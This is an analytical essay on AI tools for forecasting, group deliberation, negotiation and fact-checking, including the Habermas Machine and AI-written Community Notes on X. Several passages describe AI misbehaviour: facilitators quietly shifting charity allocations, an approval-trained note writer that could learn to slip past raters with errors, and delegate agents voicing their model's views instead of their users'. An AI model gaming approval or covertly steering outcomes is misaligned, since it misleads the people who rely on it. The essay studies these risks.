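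To advise on whether to inspect a laboratory, the system has to compare forecasts with and without an inspection while keeping everything else the same. It could make separate forecasts for dangerous and safe laboratories, and then for other differences that matter. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human forecaster but not for an AI. At least one company already tries something similar, but no study shows how well it works. Researchers can't check the predicted effect of an inspection directly against real events, because the government either inspects a laboratory or doesn't, and nobody sees the other outcome.

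The institute's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what that decision caused. AI systems can then forecast the results, which could show whether an AI that forecasts well can also predict the effects of its user's choices. A game is much simpler than a government, but an AI that failed to distinguish cause from coincidence in Freeciv would be a poor guide to AI policy.

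### Forecasts on demand

Ambient superforecasting is Forethought's name for making forecasts as easy to get as search results. Anyone could type an ordinary question about the future and receive probabilities as good as a superforecaster's. The system would work out several precise versions of the question, forecast each one, and explain how these versions might differ from what the user had in mind. It would also warn users about subjects where its record is weak.

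Seeing different versions of a question could be as useful as the forecasts. If the official asks whether the rival is about to pull ahead, the system might give a 35 per cent chance of a much stronger public model within six months, but a 60 per cent chance that the laboratory will use one internally. She might then realise that her decision depends on internal use, which the memo never mentioned. AI systems are still weak at writing good questions, however. In Good Judgment's trials, they wrote questions that relied on data that did not exist, and their rules for deciding the answer were ambiguous. *The near-term potential of AI forecasting* adds that valuable questions tend to be hard, and that forecasting them is closer to a research project than a few hours' work.

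The main attraction of AI forecasts is speed. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while one from FutureSearch takes about ten minutes and costs a few dollars. The official has only two days, so the human forecast would arrive too late. She could also rerun the AI forecast every morning, or ask about early signs of a breakthrough that would show up within weeks. AI's record on such short-term questions justifies some trust, and asking a series of them would help her notice if her long-term assumptions were wrong.

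Few institutions regularly used human forecasting, but AI forecasts already have paying users. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds have been among the quickest to buy them and that the start-up Mantic has worked for the British government. Forethought worries that people will trust the forecasts too much and that the richest users will exploit their access to better ones. Publishing where each system does well and badly would help with excessive trust, but it would do little for people who can't afford the best system.

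### Forecasts that change what they predict

If many people trust a forecast, it can change the outcome. A trusted prediction that a bank will fail can start the run that ruins it. A warning can also prevent the disaster it describes. If an AI system gives an 80 per cent chance of an accident, and the government acts on the warning and prevents the accident, the forecast counts as a squared error of 0.64 in the system's Brier score, which makes its record worse even though the warning was useful.

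An accurate forecast could make a crisis worse. Suppose a country has a 20 per cent chance of abandoning an agreement to limit AI if nobody expects it to. Suppose also that every 10 points of publicly forecast risk add 7 points to the real risk, because each side prepares for the other to leave. A public forecast of 20 per cent would raise the real risk to 34 per cent, so the forecast would be too low. The only accurate public forecast would be about 67 per cent (20 + 0.7 × 67 ≈ 67), and publishing it would more than triple the risk. Training that rewarded only accuracy would still favour that forecast.

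Forethought calls forecasts that change the outcomes they predict "self-affecting prophecies". It thinks they will become a serious problem only once people trust AI forecasters a great deal, and that this leaves plenty of time to decide how to handle them. That may be right for the general public, but a few ministers who all consulted the same system during a crisis could cause the problem much sooner. A forecaster could keep its predictions secret until afterwards, which would protect its record but warn nobody. A better solution is to publish a separate forecast for each possible response, for example an 80 per cent chance of an accident if the government does nothing and 20 per cent if it inspects. But these forecasts are claims about what each response would cause, and events can test only the one for the response the government chooses.

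## Whether AI can help groups deliberate and reach agreements

An accurate forecast can't settle disputes between people who want different things. Two ministers may agree that inspecting AI laboratories would halve the risk of an accident and still disagree about whether that is worth the delay. Groups usually resolve such disputes by talking, which takes time. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the American rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, experts and advocates reworked the rules through public consultation, and doctors and patient groups praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

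AI might shorten such processes by drafting positions a group can accept, mapping the opinions of thousands of people, or negotiating on people's behalf. Researchers have tested drafting in large experiments but know much less about how AI negotiators would perform when a lot is at stake.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a common position

The best-known drafting system is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Science* in 2024. It takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The system works like a mediator who meets each party privately, so the participants never talk to each other. One question takes about 15 minutes:

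1. Each member of a group of about five writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32 of them.
3. A second model, the personalised reward model, reads each person's opinion and predicts how much that person would agree with each draft.
4. The system turns the predictions into rankings, holds a simulated election and shows the group the most successful drafts.
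5. The participants rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the participants vote again.

Suppose Amir, Beth and Cara are discussing when a government should inspect AI laboratories. The language model drafts three statements, and the reward model predicts how much each person will agree with them on a scale from 0 to 10:

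| | Inspect without warning | Inspect with a week's notice | Inspect only after an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Beth | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Cara | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Each statement is one person's favourite, so counting first choices would produce a three-way tie. The system compares the statements in pairs instead. A week's notice wins because it beats both alternatives by two votes to one: Beth and Cara prefer it to no warning, and Amir and Beth prefer it to waiting for an accident. In some groups, three statements can beat each other in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The voting rule, the Schulze method, then compares the strength of the chains of victories between them. The method also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

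Rankings make exaggeration less useful. If Amir wrote a furious opinion and the model changed his scores to 10, 1 and 0, inspection without warning would have the highest average score (5, compared with 3.7 for a week's notice). But Amir's ranking would stay the same, so a week's notice would still win the election.

The method depends on accurate predictions. If the model wrongly predicted that Beth preferred inspection without warning, that statement would win instead. Tessler and colleagues warn that models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. They suggest showing participants their predicted votes and letting them correct any mistakes.

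### What the experiments found

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system's developers tested it on 5,734 people in Britain. For the main comparison, they trained one member of each of 75 groups as a mediator and offered that person a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred to the AI's. Participants chose the AI's statement over the human's 56 per cent of the time. That is a modest lead over amateurs, and professional mediators might have done better. The AI's statements were somewhat longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers adjusted for length.

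In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. People might like a statement more after working on it, so in another experiment everybody wrote criticisms but the researchers gave the AI only some of them. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that used their criticisms.

The process also changed opinions. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, and this gap grew by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent. When people only read and rated each other's opinions, agreement didn't change. Views converged about as much in the rounds that human mediators won, so the benefit may come from private mediation in general. If so, the AI's main advantage would be that it writes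 a statement in seconds rather than the several minutes a human takes.

People in the minority made up 29 per cent of the average divided group. Their opinions had a proportionate weight of 29 per cent in the first statement and a larger weight, about 36 per cent, in the revised one. This is reassuring if people write honestly, but it also suggests that a determined minority could gain influence by criticising every draft as harshly as possible, whatever its members really thought.

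Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 British people. Over three one-hour sessions, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinions on Brexit did not change. The assembly left out the expert testimony that usually comes before the discussion, and the Habermas Machine does not check facts, so a misinformed group could endorse a misinformed statement.

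No outside team seems to have repeated these experiments directly, but other researchers have tested AI that takes part in live discussions, with mixed results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people, in groups of three, to divide real donations between charities. Groups had five minutes to talk, and the donations totalled $7,200. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, regardless of which of the three models or two strategies they used. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, mainly because they felt it included everybody. Neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation, so user satisfaction is weak evidence that a facilitator works.

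### Mapping the opinions of thousands of people

Opinion-mapping platforms are used with groups too large for a conversation. On Polis, participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. Software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which all of them accept. In 2015 Taiwan's government used Polis in a consultation about Uber. Points of agreement from the consultation helped shape the rules adopted the following year, although nobody knows what those rules would have been without Polis.

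Polis works with votes on fixed sentences, so it gathers little information about people's reasons. A language model can read whole paragraphs, summarise each group's arguments and draft a compromise that no participant had thought of. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, which describes a 2025 project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, recommends that human participants take a final vote on any such draft to make sure it is common ground.

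Modern models can read a thousand opinions at once, but people can't easily check whether the summary omits or invents opinions. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would find common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and finally across the ten clusters. Residents could check each stage. But a view held by 200 people spread evenly across the tables would have only two supporters at each. If every table's statement mentioned it only as a reservation, the later stages might drop it.

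Participants still have to find time to read and write. Habermolt, a public website, removes most of that work by giving each user an AI agent that deliberates on their behalf. The agent interviews its user, stores what it learns, joins debates when the user is away, and writes and ranks statements. Users can correct anything the agent has written, and they get a weekly email showing the contribution most likely to misrepresent them.

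By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 140 deliberations. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) found that opinions the agents wrote unprompted were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes about their users did not write more distinctive opinions. The comparison included only 33 opinions from topic interviews, but it suggests that the agents partly expressed the underlying model's views instead of their users'. A government that treated such opinions as a public consultation could mistake similarities produced by the model for public agreement.

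Simulated groups have a similar fault. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gave AI agents the starting beliefs of people from 100 real groups and had them discuss the same problem. The agents reached full consensus far more often than the people had. Simulations could help designers test a procedure before using it, but they can't show what the public would agree to.

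France, Canada and Iceland have used citizens' assemblies in making national decisions, so governments could add AI mediation to an existing institution. To test whether the AI helps, a government could run several assemblies on the same question, give only some of them an AI mediator, and promise beforehand to respond to every recommendation. If the government adopted and kept more recommendations from the assemblies with AI mediators, that would be better evidence that the AI helps than participants' ratings are.

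### Whether agreement means better judgement

People easily agree on statements that commit them to nothing. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, gives the example "the wage should be fair", which may be popular but doesn't help anybody choose a minimum wage. The peacebuilding project found the same difficulty, and its report warns that systems that select only for agreement may favour bland statements over ones concrete enough to go into a peace agreement.

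Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement and found that none was best both at representing the participants and at giving a policymaker something to act on. AI models judged the statements, and the test covered only ten debates, so the exact ranking of the methods matters less than the conflict between the two aims.

Outside judges found the Habermas Machine's statements clearer and more informative than those of the human mediators, and participants changed their views on specific questions such as the prison population, so wording alone doesn't explain its results. But the experiments used political questions without agreed right answers, so they can't show whether the groups' judgement improved.

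*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a task that did have a right answer. Groups of three had to choose the best of three candidates for a university job. Everybody saw four facts about each candidate, and each member also saw two that the others did not. Each member's facts favored the wrong candidate, so the group could find the right one only by pooling what its members knew. People in such situations tend to discuss what they all already know. A similar failure in government can do great harm, as when American agencies each held clues to the 9/11 attacks but did not put them together.

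An AI facilitator followed the discussion without knowing the answer. After each message, it scored how useful it would be to summarise the conversation, encourage a quiet member or argue for another option, and it intervened only if one of the scores was above 70 out of 100. The right candidate was the unanimous choice of 15 of 46 groups (33 per cent) without the facilitator and 26 of 46 (57 per cent) when it addressed the whole group. The result was the same when it messaged members privately.

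This is the best evidence that AI can help a group think, but it probably overstates the gain. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to be unanimous. Some of the extra successes may therefore have come from groups in which two people were already right and the third went along with them. Part of the gain probably came from members sharing more information. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 of the private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups with no facilitator. Groups with private facilitators revealed 1.9, which could be a chance difference from groups with no facilitator.

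Some critics object to consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Oleart and Palomo Hernández fear that technical solutions of this kind take the politics out of political disputes. The developers answer that people can endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, without giving up their own views. That would be useful in an intelligence explosion, when ministers may not have time to agree on whether an AI system is conscious but could still agree on precautions. It would help only if the tool described the disagreement clearly, and choosing statements that people will approve of could favor ones that blur it.

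### Who chooses the question and the model

Whoever controls the list of options can influence the result without changing anyone's vote. If the language model had not drafted the compromise statement about a week's notice, which two of the three preferred, Amir and Beth would have outvoted Cara and the group would have chosen inspection without warning. A question such as "how should the government help AI companies to grow?" can exclude more options than any draft does.

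In the charity experiment, AI facilitators changed how much some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points, even though groups with a facilitator agreed no more than groups without one. A shift that size in a $100 million public budget would move $5.5 million. Participants also trusted the process more in the conditions where the AI influenced the result, so asking them whether it was fair would not have revealed the influence. The researchers did not instruct the AI to favour any charity, and a company or government that wanted a particular result could presumably cause a larger shift.

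Tessler and colleagues looked for such bias in the Habermas Machine and found no sign that groups moved towards whichever side its statements favoured. Google DeepMind employees ran both that study and the charity experiment, so the finding of steering did not come from a competitor. The two results show that each system needs its own test. People who commission a deliberation on AI policy could use models from several developers, let rival groups add their own options, and publish the rejected drafts. They could also run the same question twice with different models. If the recommendations differed, the public would know that the choice of model had affected them.

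### Deals made by AI delegates

In automated negotiation, each side has an AI delegate that learns what that side wants, bargains with the other side's delegate and returns with a proposal. Forethought imagines such systems finding complicated deals in minutes, helped by a trusted neutral mediator that can use confidential information from both sides.

Software can help partly because it can search many more deals than people can. A treaty with ten unsettled issues and four options for each has about a million possible versions (4^10). Human negotiators will discuss only a few of them and may miss the best trades. Suppose two countries are negotiating over inspections and a pause in training AI models. One cares more about inspections and the other cares more about the pause. Each values getting its way at 8 on the issue it cares about more and at 2 on the other. If they split the difference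 on both issues, each gets 5. If each gets its way on the issue it cares about more, each gets 8.

The other advantage is privacy, because negotiators often hide their priorities for fear that the other side will exploit them. Suppose a government wants an AI company to wait before using a new model for research. The government would accept as few as 40 days and the company would accept as many as 80, but neither has told the other. Each tells a neutral AI its limit, and the AI announces only the midpoint, 60 days.

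But even the agreed terms can reveal a secret. The company knows its own limit was 80, so if it also knows that the AI splits the difference, it can work out that the government would have accepted 40. Each side also has a reason to lie. If the company claims a limit of 50 days, the wait falls to 45. If the government also claims to need at least 70, the AI will find no deal, although any wait between 40 and 80 days would have suited both. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under broad conditions, no bargaining rule can guarantee every worthwhile trade between two parties with private limits without an outside subsidy. Software can make lying harder or less rewarding, but it can't remove this problem.

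Experiments on AI negotiators have mostly studied how they bargain. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a large competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that then negotiated with each other. It reports that warmth was crucial to success and that dominant agents claimed more of the value in the deals they reached, though dominance had no significant effect on the other outcomes. Old lessons about human bargaining therefore seem to apply to AI agents too. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) adds that an AI can stay warm when faced with hostility, or firm against emotional appeals, more reliably than a human can, and that it doesn't carry a bad mood into its next negotiation.

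This consistency could prevent some talks from breaking down because people get angry. But an agent that combines warmth with firm demands might also get a better deal than its opponent without the opponent noticing, and the richer side would probably have the better agent. The competition does not show whether a delegate understands what its client wants, which matters more in a treaty than in a game with fixed scores. Habermolt's agents had trouble understanding what their clients wanted even when they only had to state an opinion.

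### From volunteers to rivals

Nearly all the experiments used paid volunteers who had little at stake. Tessler and colleagues write that participants must be willing to contribute in good faith, a condition that rival companies and countries often don't meet. The Israeli and Palestinian participants came from communities in conflict, but they were peacebuilders already looking for common ground. The lack of movement on Brexit suggests that mediation may have the least effect on people with the most entrenched views.

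Time pressure by itself may be less of a problem. The Habermas Machine takes 15 minutes per question, and the facilitator in the hiring experiment helped in short discussions. But rivals in a crisis also need time to consult their governments and decide whether the other side is bluffing. Private mediation may even slow this down, because people who never talk to each other have little chance to build trust. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation, and this seems even more important between rivals.

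Rivals also need to know whether the other side is keeping its promises. Forethought suggests AI arms inspectors that both sides could trust not to leak secrets. An AI inspector might read all of a company's training records, report only whether it had exceeded an agreed limit, and then delete the records. This could make deals possible that no company would accept with a human inspector, who would remember what was in the records. But a company could show the inspector false records, and both sides would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the inspector. Current systems are not secure enough for this, so for now the tools are better suited to disputes inside one organisation, or between parties who already expect to keep working together.

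### When the wrong people coordinate

A tool that helps people reach agreements will also help people whose agreements harm others. The private mediator that lets AI companies agree on a slowdown could also let them fix prices, with less incriminating evidence in their emails. Conspirators planning a coup could use one to find out which officers would join them, without revealing the plan to the rest.

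Forethought warns that tools that make promises binding could also start a race to extort opponents with credible threats. Suppose a country hands control of its chip exports to an AI system that will cut off a neighbour unless the neighbour accepts the country's terms. Because nobody can call off the threat, the neighbour has good reason to give in, so each country would want to commit first. If both commitments took effect on the same day, the AI systems might carry out both threats, although neither government wanted that.

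People could also make sincere agreements too early. Two countries might settle the ownership of resources in space, or the legal status of digital beings, in the first year of an intelligence explosion and regret it by the third. An agreement that AI enforces perfectly would be harder to escape than a treaty that later governments can renegotiate or ignore. Expiry dates would help. A rule that the parties can always cancel by mutual consent would also help, but a party that benefits from the old terms would refuse.

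Advocates reply that businesses will pay for these tools anyway, so people who care about the risks do better to influence the early versions than to stay away. They also expect the public to gain more than conspirators do, which is plausible because coordination gets harder as groups grow. Five conspirators can meet in person and have only ten pairs of people who need to trust each other, while five thousand citizens resisting them have more than twelve million pairs and currently rely on parties, unions and newspapers to coordinate. Cheap facilitation would therefore remove a bigger obstacle for the citizens.

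The reply is weaker for tools that keep negotiations secret, since conspirators need secrecy more than citizens do. It therefore makes sense to develop open facilitation and opinion mapping first, and to be more careful with confidential negotiation. The law could, for example, require companies that use a private mediator to keep a sealed record that a competition authority can open with a court order. That would deter price-fixing in a country with independent courts, but it would not deter a government from using the same tools to plan its own seizure of power.

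## Whether AI fact-checking can be accurate and widely accepted

Mediators such as the Habermas Machine don't check facts, but the agendas for AI reasoning tools include fact-checking and are based on the view that too few people use or trust existing fact-checkers. Their preferred model is Community Notes on X, because it puts context directly under a misleading post while people are still reading it, and because each note needs broad agreement before it appears. AI now writes about half of the notes that X displays. AI has made fact-checks much more plentiful, but there is less evidence about their accuracy.

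### How bridging works

Twitter (now X) launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. A volunteer writes a short note, usually with sources, and other volunteers rate it as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X uses bridging, which means ranking content by whether people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. A majority vote would instead let the larger political camp choose the notes. Meta has adopted a similar algorithm, and TikTok and YouTube have their own versions of Community Notes.

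Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the model at the centre of the system. It treats each rating as the sum of four parts:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm chooses the values that best predict the real ratings, with a penalty for large values. The leniency term accounts for raters who approve of nearly everything. The algorithm infers viewpoints only from how people have rated notes. As *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) points out, it has no labels for who is left-wing or right-wing, although on X the resulting scale closely matches political leaning. When a rater and a note have similar viewpoints, the model attributes part of the rater's approval to that similarity. X typically displays a note only if its helpfulness term, which covers the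 approval that viewpoint does not explain, is above 0.40.

For example, imagine that 90 left-leaning people (viewpoint −1) and 10 right-leaning people (viewpoint +1) rate two notes. All the left-leaning raters call the first note helpful, and all the right-leaning raters call it unhelpful. The second note wins over 80 per cent of each group. If the overall mean is 0.2, everybody is equally lenient and there is no penalty for large values, the model gives these results:

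| Note and rater | Overall mean | Note's helpfulness | Rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note, left-leaning rater | 0.2 | 0.3 | −1 × −0.5 = 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Partisan note, right-leaning rater | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 × −0.5 = −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Shared note, left-leaning rater | 0.2 | 0.6 | −1 × 0 = 0 | 0.8 |
| Shared note, right-leaning rater | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0.8 |

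Ninety per cent of raters approve of the partisan note, but X would not display it because its helpfulness score is only 0.3. The other note passes easily, although only 80 per cent of raters approve of it.

X uses only one viewpoint scale to avoid overfitting (mistaking noise for a real pattern), according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). Selvam and colleagues add that extra scales might capture differences in taste, such as a liking for jokes, and agreement between people with different tastes would mean little. But one scale can also miss disagreements that cut across politics. Left-wing and right-wing employees of AI companies might all approve of a note playing down the dangers of AI, and the model would count that as agreement between opponents.

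No term in the equation measures whether a note is accurate, so a high score is evidence of accuracy only if raters checked the note or would have noticed a mistake.

### What the notes achieve

In 2024, Matthew Allen and colleagues examined Community Notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found 97 per cent of them entirely accurate, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Vaccines are a favourable subject, though, because note-writers can cite large trials and official statistics.

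People share a post much less once a community note appears under it. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* analysed 237,180 posts and estimated that notes cut later reposts by 61 per cent. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* used a different method and data from spring 2023, and estimated that notes cut later reposts by 46 per cent, likes by 44 per cent, and views by a smaller amount.

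These figures leave out everything that happens before the note appears. For misleading health posts, *Better with Experience* (2026) found that it typically took six to seven hours for somebody to write a note and about as long again for raters to reach a verdict. If a post gets 80 per cent of its reposts in that time, halving the rest reduces the total by only 10 per cent. Late notes may help explain why an earlier analysis, cited in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Notes also don't seem to change the habits of the people they correct, according to *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026).

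By January 2025, only 7.9 per cent of notes were on display, and 88 per cent were still waiting for more ratings or broader agreement. Coverage also depends on who volunteers. The most active tenth of contributors write about 58 per cent of the notes, according to research cited in *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026). *Community Notes* (2025) points out that false claims go unchecked in any language or subject that no volunteer covers.

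### AI writers and human raters

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that people and AI systems both write notes but only people rate them. X admitted its first AI writers that September. They receive posts for which users have requested a note or which users have asked X's chatbot, Grok, to verify. A new AI writer must first pass automatic tests on 50 trial notes, for example that nearly all the notes' links work. After that, it may submit 50 notes a day if the notes that raters approve outnumber those they reject by 10 per cent of its recent total, and 500 a day if the margin is 20 per cent.

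The most prolific AI writer of Community Notes is X's own Community Writer. It searches for sources, drafts several notes and discards those that other models predict raters will dislike. Human raters then decide which notes appear, and the system withdraws notes that get poor early ratings. In June 2026 it wrote 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of displayed ones, though its notes received only 22 per cent of all ratings. Miller and colleagues, who report these figures, work on Community Notes, but X publishes the ratings and the algorithm, so outsiders can check much of what they say. They also found that no AI had proposed a note for 30 per cent of the posts with a displayed note, and that human notes often did well on fast-moving subjects.

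Two outside analyses compare AI notes with human ones, and their results at first seem to conflict. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street of all the notes written between September 2025 and March 2026, found that AI notes did far better than human ones. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months, compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, and found that X displayed the human notes more often.

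| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Share displayed, all posts (R Street) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share approved among notes that reached a verdict (R Street) | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Share displayed, same posts (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Median number of ratings, same posts (Li and Bakker) | 22 | 51 |
| Average helpfulness among people who rated every note on a post (Li and Bakker) | 0.21 | 0.18 |

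R Street's figures partly reflect the posts that AI writers work on, which users have already flagged as suspicious. Li and Bakker's test, by contrast, put the AI at a disadvantage. It could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so human notes usually came first and collected more ratings. The algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When the same people had rated all the notes on a post, the AI notes did slightly better.

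This advantage varied by rater and topic. On a 100-point scale, neutral and left-leaning raters rated AI notes about 10 points higher than human ones, but right-leaning raters rated them only about 1 point higher. The AI did best on health and conspiracy theories, where it could cite established sources, and had no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated content. AI notes are therefore probably least helpful on the new and disputed claims that would matter most in an intelligence explosion.

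AI writers also have trouble telling when a correction is needed. Raters who marked AI notes "not helpful" said about half the time that the note was unnecessary. One note correctly explained where a cartoon character came from, under a post that was only a joke. Other notes are wrong. The Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI note claiming that a video of an October 2025 protest in Boston dated from 2017. Raters never approved it, but screenshots of the draft spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post he later deleted.

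Human raters can only approve or reject notes that have already been written. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of the notes on display, according to the news site Indicator. The people who run those systems therefore have much the same influence as whoever drafts the options in a group deliberation.

The Community Writer learns from past ratings, which should make its notes clearer and more neutral. But this trains it to win approval, and people in the persuasion experiments were bad at noticing which claims were false. The model could therefore learn to write notes with mistakes that raters overlook, and its ratings would stay high. To find such mistakes, experts need to check a sample of displayed notes against the evidence. Raters could also help if they could do more than score notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*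 (2026) describes "collaborative notes", in which raters suggest changes and the AI keeps revising its draft until it has stable approval or two weeks have passed.

### Asking a chatbot

X users can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and usually get a public answer within seconds. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) studied 29,294 posts that users had questioned in this way in January and February 2026. Grok gave 30,390 answers, but only 968 of the posts had a displayed Community Note. *Asking Grok* (2026) also found little overlap between the posts people ask Grok about and those that get notes.

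Grok's accuracy is harder to judge. Wack and Warren cite a test by Renault and colleagues in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. An earlier version, Grok-3, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 per cent of the time. Since the fact-checkers often disagreed, they could not all have been right, so Grok was not necessarily wrong when it disagreed with one of them. The similar rates also don't show that Grok is as accurate as the fact-checkers, since it may make different and more serious mistakes.

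Disagreement between chatbots gives a rough lower limit on their average error rate. Wack and Warren used Perplexity, an AI system that searches the web, to check some of the same claims. Excluding claims it could not resolve, Perplexity agreed with 84 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 per cent of its "false" ones. If each claim was simply true or false, at least one of the two systems was wrong on 18 per cent of them, so their average error rate was at least 9 per cent. The actual rate could be much higher, because both systems may rely on the same false report.

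An average can also hide worse performance on breaking news, when there are few reliable reports and the model's training data may be months old. The Columbia Journalism Review found an AI note from 2025 that called Donald Trump a private citizen during his second term as president. Searching the web helps, but the model may then rely on pages that propagandists published for AI systems to find, or on websites that repeat an AI system's earlier mistake. For example, a senator's post repeating the false date for the Boston video could look like independent confirmation of the note it came from. Users could catch some of these errors by tracing a claim to its source, but only 30 per cent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches.

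Fact-checking should also make people better at telling true claims from false ones, rather than more doubtful of both. Say people give true claims an average credibility of 70 out of 100 and false claims 40. If fact-checks lower both by 10 points, people believe false claims less but are no better at distinguishing them from true ones. Wack and Warren cite earlier survey experiments in which fact-checks and media literacy lessons reduced belief in false claims but also made factual information seem less credible. They also cite a review of 67 articles that found people were already worse at recognising true news than false news.

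Of the questioned posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51 per cent true. If those ratings were roughly right, about half of the doubt was misplaced. Community Notes can't correct misplaced doubt, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading. Volunteers had still written 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, but AI writers can't submit such notes. X says it plans to let confirming notes appear. Until it does, chatbots have an advantage over Community Notes because they can tell users that a surprising claim is correct. But Wack and Warren did not measure what users believed afterwards, so their study can't show whether Grok's answers made people better at judging claims.

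### Community notes for everything

Forethought's proposal for "community notes for everything" would combine a chatbot's speed with the requirement for broad agreement. Readers would see a small card next to a questionable claim on any website, with short context and a link to a fuller report. AI would write the card, which would appear at once if another model predicted that a large consensus of readers would find it helpful. Readers' reactions would later show whether the prediction was right.

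Cost would not be a serious obstacle for popular content. Forethought guesses that checking a tweet-length post would cost between 1 and 10 cents at late-2025 prices, or at most a thousandth of a cent per reader if 10,000 people read it.

AI can predict approval to some extent. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model combined existing notes into new versions and chose the one that a simulated jury of varied raters seemed most likely to approve. Contributors found these "Supernotes" significantly more helpful than the best human notes. The Community Writer's results are less encouraging and give little reason to publish notes before anyone has rated them. In June 2026 its widest feed contained about 683,000 posts. It submitted notes on about 9,000 of them, and raters approved notes on 946. Many of the other notes weren't approved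 because they received too few ratings.

Unnecessary cards would be a bigger problem across the whole web than on posts that users have flagged. Of 10,000 ordinary web pages, perhaps 200 need a card. A system that found 90 per cent of those and wrongly added a card to only 3 per cent of the rest would produce 180 useful cards and 294 unnecessary ones, and readers might soon learn to ignore them all.

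Forethought would also adjust the predictions for where the content appears and who is likely to read it. That could make the cards more acceptable, but if nearly all of a website's readers share the same politics, their agreement is weak evidence that a card is fair. Requiring predicted approval from a politically mixed group everywhere would be safer, though some websites would then get fewer cards.

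### Where agreement and truth come apart

Some claims are impossible to check when people most need an answer. If the company head in the earlier example publicly claims that a rival has automated its research, only people inside the rival laboratory may know whether it is true. A card that reads "there is no evidence for this" could be accurate, but many readers would think the claim is false. It would be better to write that the claim comes from one anonymous post and that an inspection could settle it. Raters might find this less satisfying than a verdict, so a system trained on their approval might not write it.

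One side may also reject a true claim. In the simplified model above, a note passes only if the two sides' approval rates add up to more than 120 per cent, so even if everybody on one side approves, more than a fifth of the other side must approve too. A correct note that embarrasses a political party can therefore pass if some of the party's supporters are fair-minded, but not if nearly all of them reject it. R Street found that X displayed 5.7 per cent of human notes on politics, compared with 15.8 per cent of AI notes. The AI notes' more neutral wording may explain part of the difference, but a writer can also gain approval by leaving out a fact that one side dislikes.

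People across the political spectrum can also share an outdated belief, and they may then approve a note that defends it and reject one that corrects it. This would happen more often in an intelligence explosion, because research would overturn more beliefs before people had heard about the evidence.

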